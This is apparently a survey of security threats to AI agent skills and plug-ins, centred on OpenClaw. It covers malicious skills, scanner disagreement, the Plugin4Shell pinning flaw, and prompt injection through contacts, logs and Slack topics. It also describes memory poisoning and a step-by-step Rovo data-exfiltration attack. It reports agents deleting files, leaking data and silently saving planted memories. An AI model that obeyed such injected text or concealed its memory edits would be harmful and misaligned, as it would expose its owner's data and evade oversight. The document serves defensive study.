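OpenClaw's exec allowlist, the list of commands that the agent may run without asking, played no part in this because it applies to commands that the model requests through a tool call. Here the model produced only an ordinary reply, and the owner ran the command by hand in a separate window, so even a perfect filter on the agent's commands would have made no difference. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the attack as running "entirely within the LLM context". The persuasion did, but the malware ran outside that context.

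OpenClaw could remove such a skill from its marketplace, but as with prompt injection, there was no coding error to patch. Only 28 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concern plug-ins and skills. OpenClaw's *Skills* describes a setting, added since then, that runs a check the operator chooses before any installation. If the check doesn't return a valid decision, the installation stops. For an ordinary owner, the practical rule is to treat a prerequisite relayed by an agent like advice from a stranger, and to get the program only from its maker's site.

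### Guidance planted at start-up

The Yahoo Finance skill needed the owner to do something unusual, but *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) shows how a skill can stay inactive until a routine request triggers it.

OpenClaw lets a skill register a hook, a piece of code that runs at a set point in the agent's operation. One hook runs during start-up, before the owner's first message, and can add guidance files to the context window. Legitimate uses include teaching the agent a team's working habits. The researchers found hooks in 134 popular ClawHub skills, one of which had 221,000 downloads.

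A malicious skill can use the same hook to change what the agent treats as normal. In one test, the planted text described the hidden folders that hold a project's version history as temporary files that are safe to delete. When the user later asked the agent to free some disk space, it deleted the folders. The harm came from combining the user's innocent request with the planted description, which did not itself order the agent to delete anything.

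Liu and colleagues wrote 26 such skills and tested them on a simulated computer belonging to a fictional developer, with fake passwords, keys and projects. They gave six models two ordinary requests for each skill, for a total of 312 runs. Attack success rates ranged from 16.0% to 64.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 was the most susceptible model overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most resistant. Against Claude Opus 4.6, only attacks that recommended malicious software packages worked.

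Only ten of the 26 skills tried to make the agent take a harmful action. Eight tried to make it give unsafe advice, and the other eight added advertising or similar text to its replies. These success rates therefore count an unwanted slogan the same as a stolen key. The researchers also ran the requests without planted guidance on one DeepSeek model, and some of the same outcomes still occurred, at a rate of 0.5 for changes that persist on the system and 0.22 for data leaks. The planted text was therefore responsible for only part of the success in those categories. The experiment still shows that the method works on several models and that the choice of model makes a large difference.

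The researchers reported the attack to OpenClaw but do not describe a fix. They suggest that agents accept only structured fields from skills, such as tool names and permitted actions, instead of free text. That would block this route of attack but remove most of what makes skills useful. A milder proposal is to require the user's approval for actions outside the project folder, but this would not have protected the version history, which was inside that folder.

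A skill with access to files can also write its guidance into the files that an agent reads every time it starts, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The text remains after the skill is removed, so anyone who uninstalls a suspicious skill should read those files too.

### Malicious, vulnerable or merely powerful

Published estimates of the share of dangerous skills range from 0.16% to 70%, largely because the studies count different things. A malicious skill is written to do harm. A vulnerable skill has an honest author but gives an outsider an opening, for instance by always installing the latest version of a package. A powerful skill may be able to run any command on the computer even if it has neither problem.

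Four large studies supply most of the figures. The comparison of add-ons above comes from the first, published in January 2026. In February, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) went on to run suspicious skills and watch what they did (*Do Not Mention This to the User*). *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) comes from Snyk, which sells security scanning. It appeared on a preprint server in May but is dated 5 February, so it describes the same early period. Pandey and colleagues published the newest study in October, using a scanner built by a company with which three of them are affiliated.

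| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces | Pattern search, then a language model's judgement | 26.1% have at least one "vulnerability" |
| February, Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces | Pattern search, test runs, manual review | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| May, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills from ClawHub | Rules and language models, some manual review | 13.4% have a critical issue; 76 confirmed malicious (1.9%) |
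| October, Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 listings from ClawHub and skillsmp | A model's reading of every file, plus one test run for nearly all | 70% have a powerful capability; 5.4% judged malicious or suspicious |

The January figure of 26.1% is the easiest to misread. The researchers used "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous even without harmful intent, because their method could not reliably separate them. The most common pattern in a sample they examined more closely was a dependency with no fixed version, which is ordinary carelessness. They also flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, many of which look dangerous because they are designed to probe for weaknesses. The 26.1% is a share of the 31,132 skills analysed, although Li and colleagues apply it to all 42,447 that the researchers collected. On 200 skills labelled by hand, 86.7%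 of the flags were correct and the method found 82.5% of the real cases.

The January study also reported that 5.2% of skills had patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A February study of the same two marketplaces used a stricter test and confirmed malice in 0.16%. The researchers ran each of 4,287 suspicious skills for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something alarming, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers then independently reviewed all 762. Most of those they cleared were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testers. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills confirmed as malicious.

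That 0.16% is a minimum, and the true figure is probably higher, but the evidence does not support 5%. The researchers checked 413 of the unconfirmed suspicious skills and judged that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 missed attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% of the skills they checked contained triggers that had not fired within the minute, and it is unclear how many of those would have done harm. The researchers never ran the skills that their first search did not flag.

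As with the Yahoo Finance skill, the flaws in the confirmed cases were mostly in the SKILL.md text, which contained 84.2% of the 632 flaws that the researchers catalogued. Program files contained 8.5%. Most of the skills (110) fetched and ran outside code, usually to steal credentials. Another 16 tried to override the agent's instructions, and eight did both. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of all the malicious skills, so the count reflects that person's output more than the number of attackers.

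ClawHub looked considerably worse in the same period. Snyk's 1.9% is also a minimum, since its team did not have time to review everything its scanner flagged. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, judged 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills (also 1.9%) likely malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's much higher count of over 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of the marketplace. Snyk's scanner found critical issues in only 534 skills, malicious or not, so the two companies must have counted at different times or by different rules. Attackers upload skills in batches, and a single campaign can change the percentage within days.

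A skill can be risky without being malicious. Snyk's report also describes one offered by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that checked the site every few hours and replaced its own instructions with whatever it found there. Whoever ran the site, or broke into it, could have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users. More generally, 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched content that strangers could have written.

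Pandey and colleagues scored malice and power separately. Half of their listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could read credentials. Of the 1,621 listings with the highest exposure scores, 1,306 had no sign of malice, so a marketplace that screens only for malice would pass about four-fifths of its most powerful skills.

Even their 5.4% is not a rate of hidden malware, because about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools, which have legitimate uses. The researchers treat the figure's closeness to January's 5.2% as weak support for both, but it may only show that two automated methods flag the same kinds of tool. They also left out the most popular skills and those that nobody used, so the percentages do not describe either marketplace as a whole.

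None of these figures gives an owner's chance of installing something harmful, because that also depends on which skills people install. A skill's popularity is no reassurance, since the more popular skills in the October sample were slightly more powerful.

### Permissions that grant and permissions that restrict

The obvious remedy is for the agent to enforce a manifest, like an Android app's, that lists what each skill may do. The skill format's `allowed-tools` field looks similar, but according to Pandey and colleagues, it lists tools that the agent may use without asking for confirmation, and in Claude Code every other tool remains available. A skill's author can therefore use the field to remove a safeguard but not to limit what the skill may do. Li and colleagues found that some software, including Anthropic's own toolkit for building agents, ignores the field altogether.

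Few skill authors fill in the field for declaring tools. Of 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 declared any tools, and 457 of those (59%) left out something the skill could do. Developers of phone apps and browser extensions tend to make the opposite mistake and request too much access. The difference is due to enforcement, because an app doesn't work if its developer forgets to request camera access, while a skill still works if its developer forgets to declare shell access. The field also has no way to declare access to passwords or other credentials, which an owner would probably most want to know about.

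OpenClaw lets an owner choose which skills each agent can see. This controls only visibility, and OpenClaw warns that it is "not a host shell authorization boundary". Hiding a skill from an agent that can run commands does not stop those commands from reaching the skill's files. Another part of the header lists the programs and settings a skill requires, but OpenClaw uses this list to check whether the skill can work, not to restrict what it may access.

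*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a permission manifest modeled on Android's. Each entry names a capability, such as creating a process, and says whether to permit it and under what conditions. The runtime checks these entries while the skill is in use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also recommends permissions for skills, but warns that people tire of approval requests and grant too much, which malicious skills can exploit.

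A fixed list also cannot say when an action is appropriate. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, describe a skill that records periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. If a user asks to see last week's chart, the skill also has the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's command history. Sending a report would be fine if the user had asked for it. They therefore judge each action *a* against the user's request *p*:

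*a* is over-privileged for *p* if *p* does not authorise *a*, or if the task succeeds without *a*

To test the second condition, their software generates requests that suit the skill, runs it with the action removed and checks whether the user still gets what they asked for. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) took at least one over-privileged action. This rate differs in kind from the earlier ones because it includes skills from honest developers who wrote their instructions too broadly. The software then rewrites the skill so that the action happens only when a request calls for it. In tests this cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task still worked. The remaining 11% or so would matter a great deal if a skill's developer were hostile, so the method seems better suited to correcting skills from honest developers.

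Shell access weakens any of these schemes, because shell commands can get around the rest of the manifest unless a sandbox also confines them. The travel skill does not need the shell, so its owner would lose nothing by refusing shell access. An enforced manifest that allowed only email and the calendar would prevent the skill from running a script to steal keys. Such a manifest would not have stopped the fake Yahoo Finance skill, which needed permission only to have the agent talk to its owner.

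## How skills are reviewed, scanned and pinned, and what gets through

A marketplace has usually checked the travel skill in some way before the assistant's owner installs it. Most checks examine the version the publisher uploaded, but the agent may run the skill months later, and only a few controls address whether the content has changed by then.

| Control | What it can see | What it cannot see |
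|---|---|---|
| Account-age rule | How long the publisher's account has existed | Anything in the skill |
| Pattern matching | Known danger signs, such as a command that downloads and runs a script | The purpose of the command, or the same request in unfamiliar words |
| Malware scanning | Files and web addresses that antivirus companies recognise | New malware, or harmful instructions in plain English |
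| Review by a language model | What the instructions mean and whether they fit the description | Pages the skill will fetch later, and files the model does not open |
| Version pinning | Which version the agent should install | Whether that version is safe |
| Signing | Who vouched for a copy and whether it has changed since | Whether the signer judged it correctly |

An account-age rule like ClawHub's one-week minimum slows down someone whose account a moderator has just closed, but an attacker can avoid the delay by opening several accounts in advance.

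*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that uses fixed rules to find known software flaws, because rules are fast and give the same result every time. The scanner uses a language model to check skills, because no fixed rule can express whether an instruction suits a skill's purpose. But hostile text can manipulate the model that reads it through prompt injection, so the scanner has to treat everything it examines as untrusted.

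*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), an insider account by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, describes the methods ClawHub combines to review skills. Static analysis applies fixed rules to the text and code. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, passes the files to about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess what the skill tells an agent to do. Another language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then weighs these results with the publisher's record and gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. As of June 2026, signing was only proposed as a final step.

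Some skills judged malicious were still public on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues' 31 May snapshot of public skills included 206 with a malicious verdict. Earlier in the year, at least eight skills that Snyk had confirmed as malicious were still available when it published *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. According to OpenClaw's *CLI commands*, OpenClaw also no longer blocks dangerous code by default when a user installs a plug-in, so any blocking depends on the policy the operator sets.

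### How far the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills. The last three columns show how often each scanner flagged skills that later received each verdict.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Clean | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 4,434 (6.6%) | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

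They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of skills that both scanners flagged by the number that at least one flagged:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

No pair of scanners scored above 0.104 on the index, where 1 would mean that both flagged exactly the same skills. Of the 35,600 flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three. Koc and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should not let any single scanner decide.

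That seems right, although the index exaggerates some of the disagreement. SkillSpector flags so many skills that its index with static analysis could not exceed 0.135 even if it flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 3,511 of those 4,434 skills, or 79%. The disagreement between VirusTotal and static analysis is more striking, because they flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common.

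VirusTotal's result was one of the inputs to the verdict, so its 72.8% is not an independent measure of accuracy. The data also do not give a true false-positive rate, because a model produced the published verdicts, not human reviewers. They do show that a single flag is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. Of the 5,225 skills VirusTotal flagged, only 150 received a malicious verdict, while 1,847 received a clean one. An owner who rejected every skill with any flag would reject more than half the marketplace.

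Many of SkillSpector's warnings accurately describe legitimate skills. One skill with a clean verdict and the maximum risk score copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. It does what its description says, but the user should know that it uses the login. A remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer is harder to judge. It received a suspicious verdict because it also accepted commands through Telegram, without clear access control or adequate disclosure.

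Scanners also have trouble with unusual code that has a good explanation. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) points to Anthropic's skills for Office documents, which can load a custom library into another program. Malware uses the same technique, but these skills seem to use it to get around a restriction in Anthropic's sandbox. Cisco's scanner read the explanation in the skill and rated the problem low severity.

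An attacker can also write an explanation that makes a malicious skill look legitimate. Trail of Bits made a skill that redirected software downloads to an outside server and described this as routine company set-up. Cisco's scanner, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly flagged the risk that the skill might reveal the company's internal network, and rated it safe. The team wrote four malicious skills, which between them got past the scanners on ClawHub, Cisco's scanner and the three on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. Three of the skills took less than an hour to create. The one presented as company set-up took a few hours of trial and error, which was possible because the team could keep testing new wording against the scanner.

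Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. The test supports this for attackers who tailor a skill to the scanner, but it does not measure how many ordinary malicious uploads scanners catch. The evidence on ordinary uploads is more encouraging. Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen listings that their own scanner had judged benign and found no missed threats. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 2.1% of the listings judged benign are threats, but that could still mean some 125 missed threats among all 5,971.

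Running a skill reveals different problems from reading its files. In the same study, 336 listings were flagged as threats by at least one of these methods, but only 11 were flagged by both. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 listings, 84% received the same verdict, and most of the changes were in borderline cases. A marketplace that scans a skill only once may therefore pass one that a second scan would flag.

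### Content that arrives after approval

Even a perfect scanner can check only the content it is given. In June 2026 AIR, a company that sells security for agent add-ons, tested this using a skill for building web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill contained instructions for the agent to consult the tool's online documentation, treat it as authoritative and handle any installation without bothering the user. The documentation link led to a site that AIR controlled. After the skill passed the scanners, AIR changed the linked page, and agents that used the skill followed the new instructions.

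*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the skill's file and its review on GitHub, where the file was still public in September. Hoppe notes that an honest developer might have written every instruction in it, since new software changes quickly and users dislike installation chores. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have to know Google's real address to notice.

The public file confirms how the method worked, but the number of agents it reached comes only from AIR. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports AIR's statements that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and that every scanner the company tried rated the skill safe. The new instructions collected only the user's email address. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* later described the test as having "seized control of over 26,000 agents",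 a stronger claim than collecting email addresses supports.

Skills often depend on outside software that can change in the same way, so a skill can become dangerous even if its author does nothing wrong. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, 99% of the 2,871 listings that declared a dependency had at least one with no fixed version. For 75 listings, a dependency came from a host that an outsider might be able to take over.

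Remote MCP servers are even harder to review. A plug-in can package skills and MCP servers together, as in GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), and a reviewer can pin the server's address in the plug-in's settings. But Red Hat (2026) points out that the server's operator can change the server's responses without changing the plug-in, so reviewers have no new version to check.

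### Clones that turn malicious

The July campaign on skills.sh that Zenity Labs reported in August delivered malicious instructions through updates instead of outside pages. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once many people had installed them, the attackers added instructions that collected credentials.

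The first version was harmless, so a scan would have correctly passed it. The waiting period also gave the copies a record of harmless use, which makes account age and download counts poor evidence of safety. The 1.7 million installations all came from one family of skills, and the number of people affected is unknown because one user or automated system can install a skill many times. Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty packages whose names it believes attackers had reserved for later.

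Scanning every update would give a marketplace another chance to catch the change. Pinning would have kept early users on the harmless version, but it would not have helped anyone who first installed a copy after it changed. Checking for names that closely resemble those of popular skills could have caught the copies earlier, though it would also flag honest adaptations.

### Instructions that people cannot see

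Some skills contain harmful instructions from the start, in a form that reviewers miss. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes this practice, based on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills.

An attacker can hide instructions in a skill by writing them in Unicode tag characters, which most screens do not display. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* shows how this could be done to a real skill from OpenAI. A person reading the file sees only the original text, but some models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok, can read the hidden instructions and follow them. This is one of the few problems here that a simple rule handles better than a careful reader. Software can easily find the characters, so a marketplace could reject them or display them as visible symbols.

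A cruder method is to put the malicious text far down the file. One of the skills from Trail of Bits had a very long stretch of blank lines between its harmless opening and the malicious part. ClawHub's scanner truncated the file and did not flag it, and neither did VirusTotal's model. A person viewing the web page would have had to notice from the scroll bar that the page was unusually long. A scanner should not pass a file it has not scanned in full.

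Another of the skills included a readable Python script and a compiled version that did something different. Reviewers read the script, but the computer could run the compiled version. Trail of Bits submitted a change to make Cisco's scanner reject such files, and ClawHub already allows only certain file types, which exclude compiled programs and archives. These limits are a small burden on honest authors, because most skills are text and short scripts.

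### Plugin4Shell

Pinning is the usual defence against later changes. Many marketplaces for coding agents list plug-ins that their developers keep in Git. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a 40-character hash of its contents and history, so different code has a different hash. A marketplace can pin a plug-in to the commit that somebody reviewed, and the agent should then install exactly that code.

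On 17 September 2026 AIR published a flaw in how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed plug-ins pinned to a specific commit. The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but did not check what they received. A Git branch, which is a named line of development that can move from one commit to another, can have a name that looks exactly like a commit's hash. When one did, Git used the branch. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit but then referred to it by a standard label, which a branch could also have as its name.

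The repair is a comparison after the download:

install only if hash(code received) = pinned hash

Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes this as a one-line fix. The table shows where things stood in late September, when Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

| Agent | Fix | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; the release notes do not mention the flaw |
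| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The list of changes mentions the new check; AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub's documentation described pinned plug-ins as immune to branch changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program for most users |

The flaw had no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, which many companies use to decide what to update. A company that relied on the catalogue and on Claude Code's release notes would have had no reason to treat version 2.1.179 as urgent.

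AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent can install the substituted code automatically. The attacker still needs to control the repository, as its owner or through a stolen account, and the victim must use that plug-in. GitHub also rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the main version of the attack does not work on plug-ins stored there. AIR's claim that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable appears to count everyone who uses the four products, but probably far fewer had a plug-in that an attacker could have replaced. The flaw is still serious because it defeated the precaution that careful organisations had taken.

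### Tying approval to what runs

Account rules, scans and human reviews all apply to a particular copy of a skill. The agent itself has to check that the copy it later runs is the same one. A commit pin makes this possible if the agent verifies that the code it fetched matches the pin, as the repaired versions of Claude Code and Codex do. A version label is weaker because a repository's owner may be able to move it to different code. OpenClaw's pin option for plug-ins works only for npm packages, not for installations from Git or a marketplace.

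A signature could also link the review to the files an agent loads, if the marketplace signed the exact files it had reviewed and the agent checked the signature before loading them. A signature from the publisher alone would offer less protection, since the attackers behind the cloned skills could have signed their own updates. Pandey and colleagues suggest a signed profile that lists what a specific version can do, but they have not built one.

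Hashes can also identify known malicious files. VirusTotal (2026) describes an add-on that lets an agent check files against its database. By default the agent continues if it cannot reach VirusTotal, and the optional strict setting blocks only files whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged. Changing one character in a file produces a new hash, so an attacker can easily evade this check. The same sensitivity is useful for a list of approved files, because any change makes a file fail the check.

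Trail of Bits recommends that organisations use a private marketplace with a small set of reviewed skills. If the organisation keeps its own copies, a publisher can't change or withdraw them. But somebody then has to review each update, including security fixes, and an organisation that falls behind will keep running skills with flaws that updates have already fixed. The files also need protection after installation, because an agent with shell access may be able to edit its own skills. Checking the hash each time a skill loads would detect such edits, provided the agent can't edit the list of approved hashes.

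None of these controls covers content that a skill fetches while it runs. The owner of the travel skill can avoid most of the problem by choosing a version that includes its documentation, pins every dependency by version and hash, and does not need to contact outside sites. The owner cannot get the same assurance from a skill that relies on a remote MCP server, because the server's operator can change its responses at any time. The owner can then only limit what the agent may do after reading those responses.

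## External content that enters the context window

The assistant also reads a lot of text that nobody reviews or installs. A stranger may need only the owner's email address to put text in its context window.

### Where outside text gets in

| Path | Who can write to it | Where a reviewer can trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Its publisher, and anyone who can post a comment on it | The fetch tool's response |
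| Email or invitation | Anyone who knows the owner's address | The mail tool's output, including subject lines and sender names |
| Document | Its author and anyone who has edited it | The code that extracts its text, visible or not |
| Repository file | Anyone who contributes to the project | Files the agent loads at start-up, then those it opens for a task |
| Tool result | Whoever controls the service or the data it returns | Each tool's output and error messages, including late results from background commands |
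| Shared contact or location pin | Whoever created it | The adapter code that turns it into text |
| Slack channel topic | Members with permission to edit it | The channel details in the system prompt |
| Log entry | Anyone who can connect to the gateway | From the request to the log file, then from the file to the agent |
| Link title | The program or site that supplies the link | The code that copies link details into the prompt |
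| File path | Whoever named the file or folder | The workspace details in the system prompt |

The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

Four of the OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted describe outside text reaching the model through easily overlooked routes: Slack channel details, log headers, link names and file paths. The programmers treated this text as information and did not consider that someone might write it to look like an instruction.

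In the Slack case, OpenClaw copied a channel's topic and description into the system prompt. This gave them more authority than an ordinary message, according to GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026). In the similar link flaw, OpenClaw copied a link's title and address straight into the prompt, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Code Injection in OpenClaw* (2026).

OpenClaw also put the path of its working folder in the system prompt, so a folder name with line breaks or invisible characters could break up the prompt and add instructions. An attacker would have to get OpenClaw to run in such a folder, perhaps inside a downloaded project. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) rates this flaw 8.6 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) rates the Slack flaw 3.7. The ratings use different versions of the severity scale and are based on different assumptions about the damage, so they are a poor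 guide to which attack path to close first. The Slack flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.2, and OpenClaw fixed the folder flaw in version 2026.2.15.

The log flaw is harder to spot because the text first passes through a file. When a connection to the gateway closed early, OpenClaw logged two headers exactly as the caller had written them. The caller could send almost 14,800 characters without logging in. If the owner later asked the agent to debug a problem, the agent might read the caller's text in the log. When Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) tested this, the model warned the user about the planted text and did not follow it. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13.

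Working backward from the prompt builder is safer than following data forward from the network, because a reviewer going forward might stop at a log file that looks like the end of the route. The reviewer traces each value the builder inserts back through any files or databases to something fixed in the code, something only the owner can set, or something an outsider can write.

A test on the running system can catch what this misses. The owner puts a different made-up word in each place that outside text could come from, such as a contact's name, a channel topic or a file name, then searches for those words in the text that the software sends to the model provider. If a word appears there, text from the place where the owner put it can enter the context window.

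### Wrapping outside text in a warning

The usual defence is to wrap external text in markers and add a notice that it comes from an untrusted source, as OpenClaw does with web pages.

Wrapping external content in markers and adding a notice may make the model more careful, but both are only text in the context window. The runtime does not check whether a tool call resulted from something between the markers. If the model follows a wrapped instruction, which some models do more often than others, the software carries out the resulting tool call like any other.

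An attacker can also forge the markers. If a web page contains a copy of the closing marker, the model may take the rest of the page for trusted text. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that imitate the labels separating a user's words from a tool's output. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* demonstrates an attack on OpenClaw through a web page. According to MITRE, the attack abused the agent's control tokens, which are special strings that structure the prompt. Software can make forgery harder by removing anything that resembles a marker and putting a new random string in the marker each time.

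Wrapping also protects only the paths programmers remember to wrap. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* showed that OpenClaw wrapped web pages but not shared contacts or location pins, which it inserted into the prompt as short text.

In Imperva's attack, someone sends the owner a contact with an instruction after the name in the name field. WhatsApp shows only the beginning, so the contact looks normal. The owner shares it with the assistant, perhaps to look up the person's business. OpenClaw put the name between angle brackets, but a name can contain a bracket too, so the attacker could make the contact seem to end early and the instruction seem to be part of the owner's message. In the test, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro downloaded and ran a harmless script from a server the researchers controlled.

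The same method worked with electronic business cards and the label on a location pin, but an instruction hidden in an image failed. Imperva suggests that models have had more training against hidden text in images, which is plausible. Another possible explanation is that the contact name broke out of its label, which text in an image cannot do. The tests don't distinguish between the two explanations.

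OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 moved these fields into a separate block of untrusted metadata. Imperva saw similar handling in other assistants and notes that no standard governs how software should turn such objects into text for a model.

### Cleaning text and keeping it apart

Sanitisation means removing the parts of a text that could do harm. It works well for values with a narrow format. To address the folder flaw, OpenClaw now strips line breaks and invisible characters, which hardly anyone needs in a folder name. Eye Security likewise recommended limiting the length of headers. But a cleaned folder name can still contain an English sentence, and emails don't have a narrow format.

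A stronger defence is to read outside text in a separate context. For the dentist's email, the software could start a second run of the model without tools or private data. This run would return only a yes or no and a date, and the software would check the format before passing the answer to the run that can write to the calendar. The email could still cause a wrong answer and a false appointment, but its text would never reach the run that has the shell. The protection is much weaker if the second run may return a free-text summary, because the summary can repeat the instruction. The method also suits only tasks whose answers have a predictable form.

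Using two agents does not by itself achieve this separation. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) tested a system built on OpenClaw in which one agent read incoming emails and planned the response, and another carried out the plan. The first agent based its plan on the email, so a deceptive request could still direct the second agent's actions.

Software can also record where each piece of text came from. Unlike a warning in the prompt, this record can control what the program does. For example, when OpenClaw began labeling messages passed between agent sessions, it also made its memory-building code skip them. But the labels have to be correct. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes how output from background commands could reach the model as a trusted system event, partly because some commands missed the step that should have lowered their trust level.

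### Text that returns in later sessions

Most injected text has no effect after the conversation ends, but text that the agent saves can return in later conversations. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) compare this with cross-site scripting, an attack that runs hostile code in a website visitor's browser. The reflected form affects one visit, while in the stored form the website saves the code and delivers it to later visitors too.

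OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files. MEMORY.md holds lasting notes, USER.md describes the owner, and SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md describe the agent's character. The runtime loads some of these into the prompt, and the agent can edit them as it works. The agent can check the inbox on a schedule, so an email could get it to change one of these files while the owner is away.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false entry in an agent's memory. Each agent had an inbox on a real mail server, with harmless emails and one from the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible replies did not reveal this, and the memory influenced its behaviour in a new session.

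To write the emails, the researchers trained a language model against an imitation of a typical agent on their own machines. They rewarded the model when an email planted the memory and the agent did not mention it. The attacker then had one attempt at each real agent and could not see its replies.

On 56 cases not used in training, the attack succeeded 49 times (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 40 times (71.4%) against Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit with Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on two other personal agents, NanoClaw and Hermes Agent, and remained effective against the defences the researchers tried. Seven other attack methods were less reliable.

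The experiment assumes that owners don't watch the agent's tool calls or read its memory files, which is probably true of most owners. It also assumes that the attacker can train a model for the purpose. Cruder attempts seem to do much worse. In preliminary work, Gadgil and colleagues found that outside text rarely got Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to overwrite their own memory files. In their main experiments, they instead put hostile text directly in the files, where it could influence both current and later sessions. The success rate varied considerably with the model and the attacker's goal.

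Hostile text in a memory file does not always have much effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) tested project files that told coding agents to leave out security checks. Across 36 tasks, the share of secure solutions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, another coding agent, mentioned it almost exclusively in its reasoning, which developers are less likely to read. Some agents recognised the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code.

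Companies already plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported more than 50 examples of this from 31 companies, according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*. The companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons opened the reader's assistant with a prompt that also told it to remember something, which could influence its later answers.

The files that describe the agent's character rarely need to change, so the owner can make them read-only. General memory has to stay writable, but the software could require the owner's approval before the agent saves a note after reading a stranger's text in the same run. The owner would then have to approve even harmless notes, such as a dentist's new address.

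### How data leaves

To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to receive it, and a web address that the agent opens can be enough.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates this on Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira and the document system Confluence:

1. A user uploads a file from the internet that contains hidden instructions.
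2. The user asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets, and Rovo searches Jira and Confluence.
3. Rovo follows the hidden instructions, adds the contents of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site, and opens it.
4. The attacker reads the data in the site's logs.

Rovo did not ask for approval, and the chat showed only its suggested ticket updates. Turning off web search for the whole organisation did not help, because that setting did not disable the tool for opening pages. PromptArmor told Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. Atlassian did fix RovoBlast, a separate flaw in which a crafted link made Rovo leak company data, according to *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026).

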